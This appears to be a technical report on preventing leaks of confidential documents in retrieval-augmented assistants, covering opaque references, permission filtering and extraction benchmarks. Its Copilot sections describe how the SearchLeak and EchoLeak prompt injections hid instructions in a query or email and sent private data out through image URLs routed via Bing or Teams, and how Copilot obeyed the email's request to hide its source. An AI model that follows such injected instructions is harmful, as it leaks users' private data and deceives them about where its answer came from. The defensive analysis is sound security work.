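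Developers can build the same design on Anthropic's service by entering "S2" as both source and title. This departs from Anthropic's general advice to use clear, permanent addresses and descriptive titles, which suits services where every reader may see every source. AWS's *SearchResultBlock* lists the same two fields as required when a developer passes search results to a model on Amazon Bedrock. The German company Aleph Alpha has built much of this design into its product. In its *File Search*, the model receives numbered passages and writes the numbers into its answer, and separate annotations link each number to its source. The service also forwards the user's authorisation to the document search, so the search can apply that user's access rights.

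### What opaque references leave exposed

The label hides a document's name only in the metadata. If page one of the Leeds plan has the heading "Tarnside acquisition: consequences for Leeds", the name is part of the chunk text and the model can repeat it. Page headers, signatures, email subject lines and references to other files cause the same problem. For example, a harmless memo might contain "see Leeds redundancies March.docx for the numbers", which would expose the other document's file name.

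Headers that engineers add at indexing, like the ones Yousuf and colleagues tested, are easier to overlook. Once a header is in the text, leaving out the metadata fields in step 2 won't remove it. The system has to store the header apart from the text, use both for the search, and send only the text to the model.

Even when a retrieved chunk contains no source metadata, the model may describe the source in its answer. An answer that begins "According to the board's plan for job cuts at Leeds" identifies the document well enough for most purposes, and a lookup table will not detect it. Opaque references help hide the source's identity, but they do little to keep the model from disclosing facts and nothing to keep it from copying wording.

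### Whether answers get worse without metadata

Yousuf and colleagues showed that metadata helps a system find documents, but removing it from the model's context does not affect the search, which is over by then. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested how metadata in the context affects the model's answers. They converted passages into short factual records and added information in layers: first the dates between which a fact was valid, then confidence scores and notes on conflicting sources, and finally provenance (the source's web address, the date of extraction and a count of how often someone had verified the fact). They scored answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the words of an answer match the correct one.

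Provenance is the layer closest to what an opaque reference removes. Adding it raised F1 by 0.049 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four linked facts. The same step also deleted an identifier field that had been cluttering the records, and the researchers attribute about 40% of the gain to that deletion, which leaves roughly 0.03 for the source information. On TempLAMA, whose questions ask for facts at a given date, provenance lowered the score. The paper reports this loss as 0.040 in its discussion but 0.011 in its main results, and does not explain the difference.

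Withholding the source slightly hurt performance on one kind of question and helped on another. These figures come from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, mostly in pilot runs of 50 questions with three random seeds, and such small effects could easily change with newer models. The models' written reasoning also suggests that they make little use of source names. The smaller model's explanations referred to provenance 0% of the time, and only 3% of the time when the prompt told it to cite provenance for every claim. The researchers suggest that a credible source name may instead make a model more willing to answer from what it learned in training, though they did not test this.

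A long random string in front of every chunk may hide the path completely but still make answers slightly worse, so a short label such as S2 is probably better than forty hexadecimal characters.

Validity dates alone raised F1 on TempLAMA by 0.220, far more than provenance did on either set of questions. They did not help on a third set, TimeQA, where the model had to follow events through a paragraph. Calderbrook could reasonably keep a document's date in the context and drop its path, title and author. It might also have to keep the name of the plant, which the chunk may not mention. However, the experiment used public facts about footballers and presidents, and titles could well matter more for questions about a drive full of nearly identical contracts.

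Author names are also a problem because they affect which documents a model cites. In his thesis, Abolghasemi labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels swapped. The labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18%, and all three models favoured documents labelled as human, even when a model had written them. With Llama 3, 49.2% of citations were correct without labels. When a model had written the relevant documents, this rose to 57.2% if they were falsely labelled as human and fell to 45.4% if the labels were true.

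Adding the labels changed the share of correct answers by at most 2.4 percentage points on the same set of questions. Hiding the author from the model may therefore make its citations fairer with little effect on accuracy. However, the main experiment tested only a crude human-or-machine label, so it is only a guess that "Board Secretary" would draw citations away from "Leeds Canteen Committee".

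### Citation markers left in the text

Systems that use labels sometimes leave them in their answers. In *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer using GPT-5 found strings such as `turn0file2` at the end of answers. Others reported the same with GPT-5.1. Several had told the model to omit the markers, but this worked only some of the time.

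A second thread, *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, is more worrying for privacy. The developer had switched off the option to show search sources, but customers still saw the markers, first with GPT-5.2 and then with GPT-5.4. Someone replying suggested that the model had repeated the separator instead of ending each citation with a special invisible character, so OpenAI's program no longer recognised the citation and left it in the answer.

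OpenAI's newer Responses API is designed to return clean text and a separate list of citations, which the developer can insert or ignore. Replying to axelrothing's question in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, an OpenAI engineer said that developers no longer had to remove citations from the text, a task the engineer called "annoying and error-prone". This design is also better for privacy, because an application that ignores the list shows no sources, but it depends on the model writing its citation markers correctly.

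Stray markers have also appeared in published documents. In a version of the May 2025 MAHA health report that had 522 footnotes, some web addresses contained "oaicite", a tag from OpenAI's citation system, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald. The White House removed several of the tags on 29 May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts scrutinize ‘MAHA’ report’s AI use*. Wikipedia volunteers look for `turn0search0`, a marker that people have pasted into articles with ChatGPT's text since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Here’s how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*.

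None of these cases revealed the name of a private file. The tags in the health report showed that somebody had used ChatGPT, which embarrassed the government but exposed no source. A marker like `turn0file6` reveals slightly more. OpenAI numbers the results of each search from zero, so the marker implies that the assistant searched a set of files and got at least seven results. This could help someone probing whether a collection holds anything on Tarnside.

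The damage stayed small because the labels meant nothing to outsiders. If a developer uses file paths as labels, any formatting error can expose a path. OpenAI's sample code would make this worse because it removes only markers that match its expected format. A marker containing `/Board/Tarnside acquisition/` fails the check on permitted characters, so the code leaves the whole marker in the answer for the user to read.

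## Microsoft 365 Copilot and leaks through links in answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search an employee's mailbox, calendar and chats, as well as the company documents the employee can open.

According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, Copilot retrieves this material through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a company's Microsoft data. Microsoft calls the search "security trimmed" in its security guide, meaning that it returns only items the person asking has permission to see. If Calderbrook restricted its board folder to the board and the head of human resources, the packer's question about leave would not retrieve the redundancy plan.

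This arrangement leaves two gaps. One is that the permissions may be wrong. If the board secretary once shared the folder with the whole company so that one colleague could open it, Copilot would treat the packer as authorized to see the plan. Microsoft calls this oversharing.

Data can also leak when permissions are set correctly. The head of human resources may read the plan, so Copilot can use it to answer her. But if the answer contains a web address with a sentence from the plan inside it, opening that address sends the sentence to whoever runs the site. A permission filter doesn't prevent this because it checks only who is asking. According to Microsoft's guide, an attacker who takes control of Copilot this way can reach only what the user can reach. For the head of human resources, that includes the Leeds plan.

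### SearchLeak

On 4 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw that let attackers collect data through a URL in Copilot's answer, in its advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, published the details eleven days later in *SearchLeak* (2026).

The victim had to click one link. It led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it. The link opened Copilot's search page with a query already filled in, which Copilot followed as an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's data and put the text it found in the address of an image in its answer. To show the image, the browser had to request that address, which sent the text out.

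Two safeguards should have prevented this leak. Copilot converted web page code in its answers to harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. Microsoft also allowed the page to load images only from approved sites, but these included its search engine, Bing, which has a function that fetches an image from any address it receives. The browser sent its request to Bing, whose server then contacted the attacker's server.

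The published demonstration stole an email's subject line, which is enough to reveal a login code if the subject line contains one. According to Varonis, the attack could also reach the text of emails, meeting details and any file the victim could open in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's two document stores. Varonis gives salary information and acquisition plans as examples. A single image address can't hold a whole report, but the sentence about the 140 staff at Leeds would fit easily.

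Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory rates the flaw as critical and lists it as not exploited, but does not describe the repair. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports less severe numerical scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Varonis also found a one-click flaw that sent data out of Copilot's consumer version, according to an article from the United Nations University.

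### EchoLeak

A year earlier, researchers at Aim Security had shown that an attacker could do this without the victim clicking anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary email that anyone outside the company could send to an employee.

The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved it along with the company's documents. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it in an image URL, and the model followed them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because nothing in the model's context reliably separates instructions from material to read.

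The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many routine subjects. One section covered leave of absence, so a question like the packer's might have retrieved the email.

The attack got past four safeguards:

- Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise such instructions, but the researchers had worded the email as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI.
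- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed some of the ways to write them.
- The browser again accepted images only from approved sites. This time a function of Microsoft Teams passed the request on.
- Copilot normally names its sources, which would have pointed to the email. The email asked the reader never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

Copilot can't send an email until the user approves it, but displaying an image needs no approval. The attack could therefore have taken anything in the model's context, including the retrieved files and earlier messages in the conversation.

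According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, a month before the public disclosure. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3, and the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, the same score as SearchLeak.

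Microsoft (2025) wrote in July that when someone reports a flaw, the company also protects against variants and the general class of problem. Yet a year later SearchLeak got around the same safeguard by using Bing, and bing.com was on the list of approved image sites that Ravia had published. Microsoft had evidently closed the route through Teams but left at least one other approved site that would fetch an outside address.

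The basic pattern also appears outside Microsoft. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, counted about a dozen products with similar flaws. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The GeminiJack flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise involved all three.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak were both demonstrations by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. Outsiders can't easily check such statements. In SearchLeak, for example, Bing's server sent the last request, so a customer's network records would show a connection to Bing but none to the attacker.

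### The confidential mail fault

Companies can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on emails and files, then set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from using anything with that label. Early in 2026, a fault caused Copilot Chat to summarise some labelled messages in customers' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies, with no attacker involved. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice that labelled messages "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat" and attributes the fault to a code error.

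Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. Microsoft publicly confirmed it on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix worldwide, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). The inbox was unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent replies may include the incoming emails they answer.

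Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since Copilot still searched with each user's own access rights and mostly summarised people's own mail back to them. But a company that labels its mail wants to control how people use it as well as who can open it. If the head of human resources asks Copilot to draft a cheerful spring update for all staff at Leeds, and it draws on her sent mail about Tarnside, she has to notice the problem before she sends the update.

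Even a policy that successfully blocks a document's content may reveal that the document exists. *Code Error* describes a test in which someone sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. In an earlier test, reported in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), the chat showed no trace of the blocked document, but Microsoft's preview documentation from the same month said that blocked items would still appear among the citations. A company that relies on such a policy therefore has to check how it currently behaves, for instance with a planted document.

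### Which defence would have stopped which fault

The table compares the main defences with the three known faults and with ordinary oversharing.

| Defence | SearchLeak | EchoLeak | Confidential mail fault | Overshared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside links and images before display | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Separate retrieved text from instructions | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Keep outside email away from the model | No | Yes | No | No |
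| Enforce labels | Protects labelled items only | Protects labelled items only | Yes; this control failed | Protects labelled items only |
| Exclude sites from search | Protects files on those sites, not mail | Protects files on those sites, not mail | No | Yes in Copilot, but people can still open the files |

**Blocking links and images.** Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Blocking outside addresses is deterministic, but the guarantee covers only the routes the designers thought of. Stopping both attacks would have required removing the images before the browser received any part of the answer, and excluding every site that fetches addresses for other people from the list of approved sites. Varonis recommends both changes.

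A service can also rewrite all image addresses to go through its own relay, which accepts only addresses the service has signed. Reddy and Gujral expect this to stop an attack like EchoLeak, though they worked from public reports and ran no experiments. However, an assistant that blocks all outside links can't give readers working citations to web pages.

Browser rules don't help when the assistant itself opens the address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which a hidden instruction in an email made the service's own servers send out data from a Gmail inbox. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack on assistants that automatically preview links, and it caused an outside request about 89% of the time. Checks on the answer's text missed 95% of the successful attacks because the answer looked normal. A service that opens links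 itself also has to control its outgoing network requests.

Microsoft uses a technique called Spotlighting to separate retrieved text from instructions. The service puts markers around the text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it, and tells the model not to obey any instructions it contains. This might have stopped EchoLeak, but Microsoft classes the technique as probabilistic, meaning it doesn't guarantee protection. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested a similar separation on an assistant that held a secret, and reworded attacks still succeeded 38.8% of the time. Spotlighting would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instruction arrived as the user's own query and not in a retrieved document.

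A newer control keeps email from outside the company out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft scheduled it for June to August 2026 and left it off by default, according to a copy of its notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*. If turned on, the control would have kept EchoLeak's email from reaching the model. But Calderbrook is negotiating an acquisition, and its managers would probably want Copilot to find the emails that the lawyers and Tarnside's owners sent last week.

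**Enforcing labels.** If the label policy had worked and someone had labelled the Leeds plan, Copilot could not have put its contents in an image address during either attack. However, according to Microsoft's documentation, the policy doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive. Copilot could still use an invitation headed "Tarnside: Leeds job cuts", for example. Microsoft counts such access controls as deterministic, but the 2026 fault shows that the guarantee also depends on the code being correct.

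Microsoft offers two ways to keep overshared files out of Copilot. Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen SharePoint sites. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that the files stay in the index so that legal searches can still find them, but a flag excludes them from Copilot. Files that a user had recently opened could still appear in Copilot until Microsoft began to change this in the summer of 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). Restricted SharePoint Search instead limits Copilot to an approved list of sites, plus files that the user owns or has opened before.

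Neither setting changes who may open a file. If Calderbrook hid the board's site, the packer could no longer come across the redundancy plan by asking about leave, but she could still open it from a link a colleague forwarded. Restricted Content Discovery also can't cover OneDrive, where the board secretary may well keep a draft. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing the setting can make search and Copilot less effective. Microsoft presents the approved list as a way to gain time while a company reviews its permissions. At Calderbrook, that review would have to find and remove the board secretary's old sharing link.

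## Permission checks before and after retrieval

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches with the user's access rights, but a company that builds its own assistant has to add a permission check. *Securing the Agent* (2026), which presents a design for assistants shared by several organisations, reports that retrieval without this check leaked one organisation's data to another in 98–100% of test questions.

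A system can check permissions before or after retrieval. In fetch-then-filter, it finds the ten chunks closest to the question and then discards any the asker isn't allowed to see. In the other design, it filters first and searches only the permitted chunks. When they work properly, both designs keep the Leeds redundancy plan out of the model's context, but they differ in what they reveal in the process and in how they fail.

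### Ten chunks, two designs

Suppose the packer at Calderbrook asks about four subjects, and the assistant wants ten chunks for each. The numbers are invented.

| Subject of the question | Forbidden chunks in the ten best | Left after fetch-then-filter | Found by searching permitted chunks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking leave in March | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Job changes at Leeds | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Tarnside Dairy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
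| Wexcombe Dairy, in which the board has no interest | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A similarity search returns the ten nearest chunks, even if they match poorly. If the packer gets ten irrelevant sources for Wexcombe and none for Tarnside, she can work out that the filter removed something. An unusually thin answer is also a clue, even if she can't see the sources. When the system searches only permitted chunks, she gets ten results each time, as if the plan did not exist. Some systems also drop chunks below a minimum similarity score, which makes an empty list weaker evidence of filtering because it may just mean that nothing matched.

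The usual remedy for short lists is to fetch more chunks than the answer needs. OpenFGA, an open-source program for managing permissions, advises fetching two or three times as many. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of hidden documents in vector databases, gives the exact condition for when this fails. If the system needs k chunks and fetches αk, the list comes up short whenever the hidden share of the fetched chunks exceeds

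1 − 1/α

With 20 candidates for ten places (α = 2), the list is short if more than half the candidates are forbidden. With 30 candidates, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

Whether fetching extra chunks helps depends on the share of chunks hidden from the user for a particular question, which can be far above the average. Board papers might make up 1% of Calderbrook's collection, but chunks about the same subject lie close together, so a question about Tarnside could retrieve 30 forbidden chunks in a row. Fetching extra chunks therefore helps with the question about leave but not with the one about Tarnside, which is the kind a curious insider would ask.

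Fetch-then-filter also retrieves the forbidden text from the database before checking permissions. Before a chunk of the redundancy plan reaches the filter, it may pass through a reranker (a second model that sorts the results more carefully), a cache and a debugging log, and the cache and log may keep copies. If a programmer adds a feature and forgets to call the filter, the chunk reaches the language model unchecked.

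### How much forbidden text gets through

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a finding from *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026) that fetch-then-filter exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. The survey doesn't specify whether the text reached the model, the user or only the filter.

Namboothiri's definition of a correct system suggests the last of these. It requires the system to determine permissions before selecting candidate chunks, and it counts "semantic overfetch" as a failure. By that standard, a system fails if its search picks up a forbidden chunk, even if the filter then discards it. So the 86.1% probably describes how often the filter had something to remove, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than showing users forbidden text that often.

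*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that store information for later conversations, checked the exact text given to the model for forbidden items. Without any permission check, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained at least one. With a check before ranking, none of 200,000 did. Filtering after retrieval also let none through, so a late check can protect the model's context if it runs every time.

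The early and late checks also found exactly the same amount of relevant material. However, the late check could never run short, because it fetched 20 items and there were only eight distracting ones. With no check, the share of relevant, permitted items in the top five was 0.298 lower than with either check, presumably because forbidden items had taken their places.

### A rule inside the database

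One way to prevent a forgotten filter call is to have the database apply the rule. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) tested this with 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants (customers or departments that share one system). The first arrangement searched for similar vectors, looked up the metadata in a separate table and merged the two in application code. The second kept everything in one PostgreSQL database and used a single query with conditions on tenant, date, category and permitted users.

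Over 1,000 queries, the first arrangement returned another tenant's data 0.2% of the time, or twice. The second never did.

The 0.2% rate is weak evidence about real systems because it depends on how Budigi and Sirigiri simulated faults in the application's filter code. The zero rate is more informative because it follows from the design, in which the database removes other tenants' rows before it returns anything.

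Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query spells out the permission conditions, so a programmer could leave one out, even though they call the query "correct by construction" and argue that nobody can forget the filter. PostgreSQL's row-level security attaches the rule to the table instead, so the database applies it even when a query omits it. The application still has to pass the right person's identity to the database.

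Searching only permitted rows did not slow the database. A query with conditions on tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 0.91 for a search with no conditions and 1.77 for the split arrangement. The benchmark was small, though, and Budigi and Sirigiri acknowledge that specialised vector databases are faster for plain similarity searches over 100 million vectors. For very large collections, they suggest keeping recent documents in PostgreSQL and moving older ones to a vector database, where they expect most searches to need little filtering. Calderbrook would have to be careful with this approach, because a three-year-old settlement agreement is as confidential as a new one.

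A company could instead give each department its own collection. This separates the files firmly but costs more, and a file that two departments need has to be stored in both collections. A post on the AWS Architecture Blog recommends one shared collection with a check at retrieval, partly because administrators can then change access rules within minutes.

### A working system with roles and labels

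*Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026) describes a small prototype that holds 16,412 medical questions and answers, each labelled with one of 16 types, such as symptoms, treatment or research. A separate database records which types each role may see. Patients get general information and advice on prevention, doctors also get clinical material, and administrators get everything. The design follows a US health privacy rule that limits access to the minimum necessary.

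Suppose a researcher asks about treatments for an eye disease:

1. The system looks up her role and the types it permits.
2. GPT-3.5 reads the question and labels it "treatment".
3. Researchers may not see treatments, so the program removes that type from the search condition.
4. The vector database searches only chunks whose type is permitted. If nothing accessible remains, she gets a warning instead of an answer.

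The language model interprets the question, but ordinary code applies the permissions, which limits the damage when the model is wrong. In one demonstration, the system labelled a researcher's question about clinical trials "outlook" instead of "research". Researchers can see both types of document, so she still got an answer. If the model had chosen a type she wasn't allowed to see, the system would have refused her unnecessarily. A wrong label on a stored document is more dangerous because the filter would release the document to people without permission to see it.

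Chen and Taipalus demonstrate access control with a handful of examples and don't report a leak rate. One example contradicts their written policy, because a patient gets an answer about leukaemia symptoms even though the policy lists symptoms among the types added for doctors.

In a test with 500 questions, filtering raised the share of retrieved material that was relevant from 0.89 to 0.95 and a score for correct answers from 0.49 to 0.56. These gains came from matching the subject, since a question about symptoms retrieved only chunks about symptoms, so they don't show that checking permissions improves answers.

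The prototype's refusals also reveal that restricted material exists. One begins, "This treatment information is intended for healthcare professionals." That does little harm in a hospital, where everyone knows treatments exist. But if Calderbrook's assistant told the packer that redundancy information was intended for the board, it would confirm the rumour.

### Letting a language model decide

Labelling documents takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a language model judge access instead. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARBITER* using Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which each kind of character can use only certain spells. Their test used 603 spell descriptions and 389 questions, 261 of which the system was supposed to refuse.

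In ARBITER, the user's role is known in advance. A language model uses short descriptions of all the roles to identify those in which someone might reasonably ask the question, and refuses if the user's role is not among them. The same model later checks the answer.

ARBITER reached an F1 score of 0.89 with the best of four models. In this test, F1 combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden questions that the system refused). A static rule that matched the user's role to each spell's tags scored 0.93 to 0.94.

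That difference in F1 looks small partly because F1 also counts needless refusals, and both systems wrongly refused roughly a quarter of the 128 legitimate questions. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static rule let through about five with the same model.

Some of the static rule's failures came from the model's training rather than from permissions. The rule withheld the spell description, but the model had learned the spell in training and answered anyway. No model has learned the Leeds plan in training, so a static rule would probably work better on Calderbrook's private files than it did on a famous game.

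ARBITER's first check, which judges the question, would not have stopped the packer's original request either, because any packer may ask about leave in March. Only the check of the answer could then prevent a leak.

Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a filter that screens what leaves the company, whereas a permission filter controls which documents an employee can reach. Their assistant, built for the Korean car industry, sometimes sends questions to an outside model to get background information. The filter blocks questions that would reveal confidential engineering details to that model's provider.

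When every sensitive question named a project, the filter caught 99.01% of them. Recall fell to 74.35% on a larger set that also included sensitive questions without project names, such as one asking why a door bracket had to move. The paper's counts imply that the filter caught 100 of the 101 questions that named a project but only 42 of the 90 that didn't, or 47%.

A human expert caught 76.44% of the same mixed set, only slightly more than the filter did. Many of the questions are hard to judge from their wording. "How many people will we lose in March?" could come from a manager planning for the holidays or from one who has read the redundancy plan.

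*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions should be made outside language models and give the same result every time, while AI helps people write and review the rules. The test results support this division. A learned filter could still help find badly labelled files, since a person can check its suggestions before they take effect.

### Labels for the filter, text for the model

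The filter uses a chunk's source folder and the list of who may open that folder, but the model usually needs only the text and perhaps the date. The server can therefore remove the access labels after checking them and replace the file's path with an opaque reference.

Default settings can expose permission data to the model. In LlamaIndex, for example, when a developer adds a list of permitted readers for the permission filter, the list also goes to the model unless the developer excludes it.

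Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends storing permissions as identifiers from a company's user directory, because these stay the same over time. Accidental disclosure is also less harmful, because these long codes reveal much less than a group name like "Tarnside deal team".

### Stale, inherited and missing permissions

Microsoft's design copies each document's permissions into the search index when it loads the document, and filters on that copy when someone asks a question. If the board withdraws the human resources team's access to the board's folder at noon, but the index updates at midnight, the whole team can still get answers from the redundancy plan in that folder for twelve hours. Removing one person from the team could take effect at once, provided the application looks up that person's current groups for every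 question.

Fetch-then-filter has the advantage that it can check current permissions. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, a check after the search responds quickly when someone hides a document, whereas a filter inside the index depends on how soon the database registers the change.

Calderbrook could check permissions both before and after retrieval. The system would search only the chunks permitted by its copied labels, then check the ten results against the live permissions before passing them to the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes newer designs that verify permissions again at this point. The second check would rarely shorten the list, since it would remove only chunks whose permissions had just changed.

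Neither check can catch oversharing, where a permission is up to date but wrong. This can happen by accident, because files generally inherit access rights from their folder. If the board secretary saves a copy of the plan in the Leeds plant's shared folder to print it there, the copy takes on that folder's rights and the packer can open it.

Some documents have no label, so the filter needs a rule for them. Liu and colleagues tested two such rules with four small language models. When all labels were present, no forbidden document got past the filter. When 12.5% of labels were missing and the filter admitted unlabelled documents, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through, and the models copied long passages from forbidden documents in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases.

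Rejecting unlabelled documents brought both figures back to zero. F1 on ordinary questions fell modestly, from 0.250–0.369 across the models with complete labels to 0.226–0.349. But this rule only helps when a label is missing. Wrong labels also let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents, because the filter can't distinguish a board file mislabelled "all staff" from one that all staff may read.

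### Documents with mixed contents

The minutes of a Leeds site meeting might cover the canteen's opening hours, the shift calendar and redundancies. If the whole file has one permission label, Calderbrook must either withhold the opening hours from the packer or show her the redundancies. Labelling each chunk separately would solve this, but someone has to read the minutes to identify the sensitive chunks.

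*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with assistants that query company databases, divides the access decision into three steps. The system checks whether the user may access the person or company in question, then the relevant business area, and finally which individual fields it should mask. It should make these checks before it offers the user a choice between similar names. If the packer types "Tarnside" and the assistant asks whether she means the Tarnside milk contract or the Tarnside acquisition, it has revealed the acquisition before searching for anything.

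Permitted documents can also reveal a secret when combined, and a filter that checks each document separately would not prevent this. Namboothiri lists "cross-domain synthesis leakage" among the ways authorisation can fail. At Calderbrook, a shift calendar might end on 8 March, a supplier's letter might cancel the plant's packaging order from April, and a room booking might mention a staff consultation. The packer is allowed to see all three, and an assistant asked what is happening at Leeds in the spring could combine them in its answer.

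### What an authorised person can pass on

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, assistants in shared workspaces check rights at retrieval but not when they display the answer. If the head of human resources asks about Leeds in a channel with 40 members, all 40 can read the answer. A stricter filter would use only documents that everyone in the channel may open. In a large channel, that might leave few useful documents.

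Even in a private conversation, the head of human resources can ask for the plan page by page and paste it into an email. The filter doesn't block her requests because she has permission to read the plan.

Liu and colleagues measured copying from documents that the organisation did not want quoted. A company might license a technical handbook so that staff can get answers from it but not copies of it. Without any controls, the four models copied passages of at least 20 tokens from 64.1% to 89.1% of such documents. A correct permission filter reduced this to between 29.7% and 46.9% by removing documents that the asker could not access. The remaining copying came from documents that the asker was allowed to use. Only 16 of the 118 studies in the survey considered an authorised user as the attacker.

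## A benchmark of four defences against document extraction

Suppose Calderbrook has spent years compiling a food-safety handbook and gives its suppliers an assistant that answers questions from it. Every supplier may ask about any page, so a permission filter would remove nothing. But a competitor could sign up as a supplier and try an extraction attack, collecting the whole handbook one answer at a time.

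### Fetching and repeating

Each question in an extraction attack has to make the search fetch documents that the attacker doesn't have yet and make the model repeat them. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their attack from one part that steers the search and another that asks for the retrieved text. They tested it with 250 prompts on emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company. The prompts fetched 452 different emails, and 116 of the prompts got GPT-3.5 to copy at least 20 tokens from them.

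A prompt that gets the system to fetch documents may not get the model to repeat them. When Zeng and colleagues had the system fetch more documents per prompt, the number that leaked grew much more slowly than the number fetched, perhaps because the model tended to copy from only one of them. A defence can therefore work by blocking either the fetching or the copying.

### Six attacks and four defences

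Researchers had tested their attacks on different collections, with different models and measures of success, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues), presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, tested six of these attacks under the same conditions. It used four collections (conversations between patients and doctors, the Enron emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia) and three embedding models for the search.

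Three of the attacks choose their search text more or less at random. The other three are adaptive:

- DGEA directs each question at subjects far from anything it has already collected.
- CopyBreak alternates between new subjects and the text likely to surround a passage it already has.
- IKEA asks ordinary-looking questions and returns to subjects that produced useful answers.

IKEA is the only one of the six that never asks the model to repeat its documents.

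The four main defences act at different points:

- A question filter uses a language model to judge each question and reject apparent extraction attempts before the search.
- A similarity threshold drops any chunk that is not similar enough to the question, even if it is among the best matches.
- A secrecy instruction tells the answering model not to reveal raw or private text from the documents.
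- A summary instruction tells it to summarise the documents and include only what the question needs.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the threshold gives the strongest protection. Their evidence depends on a score that is easy to misread.

### What the retrieval score measures

The score covers only the fetching half of an attack. It divides the number of distinct target documents fetched by the number of all chunks fetched, including repeats:

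score = |(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_T) ∩ D*| / (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |R_T|)

Here R₁ is the set of chunks that the first question fetches, T is the number of questions, and D* is the set of documents the attacker wants. In the main experiments each email or conversation is stored whole, so each chunk is a full document. If the attacker wants the entire collection, the score is the share of fetched chunks that were new to the attacker.

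These are the average scores over the four collections:

| Attack | No defence | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

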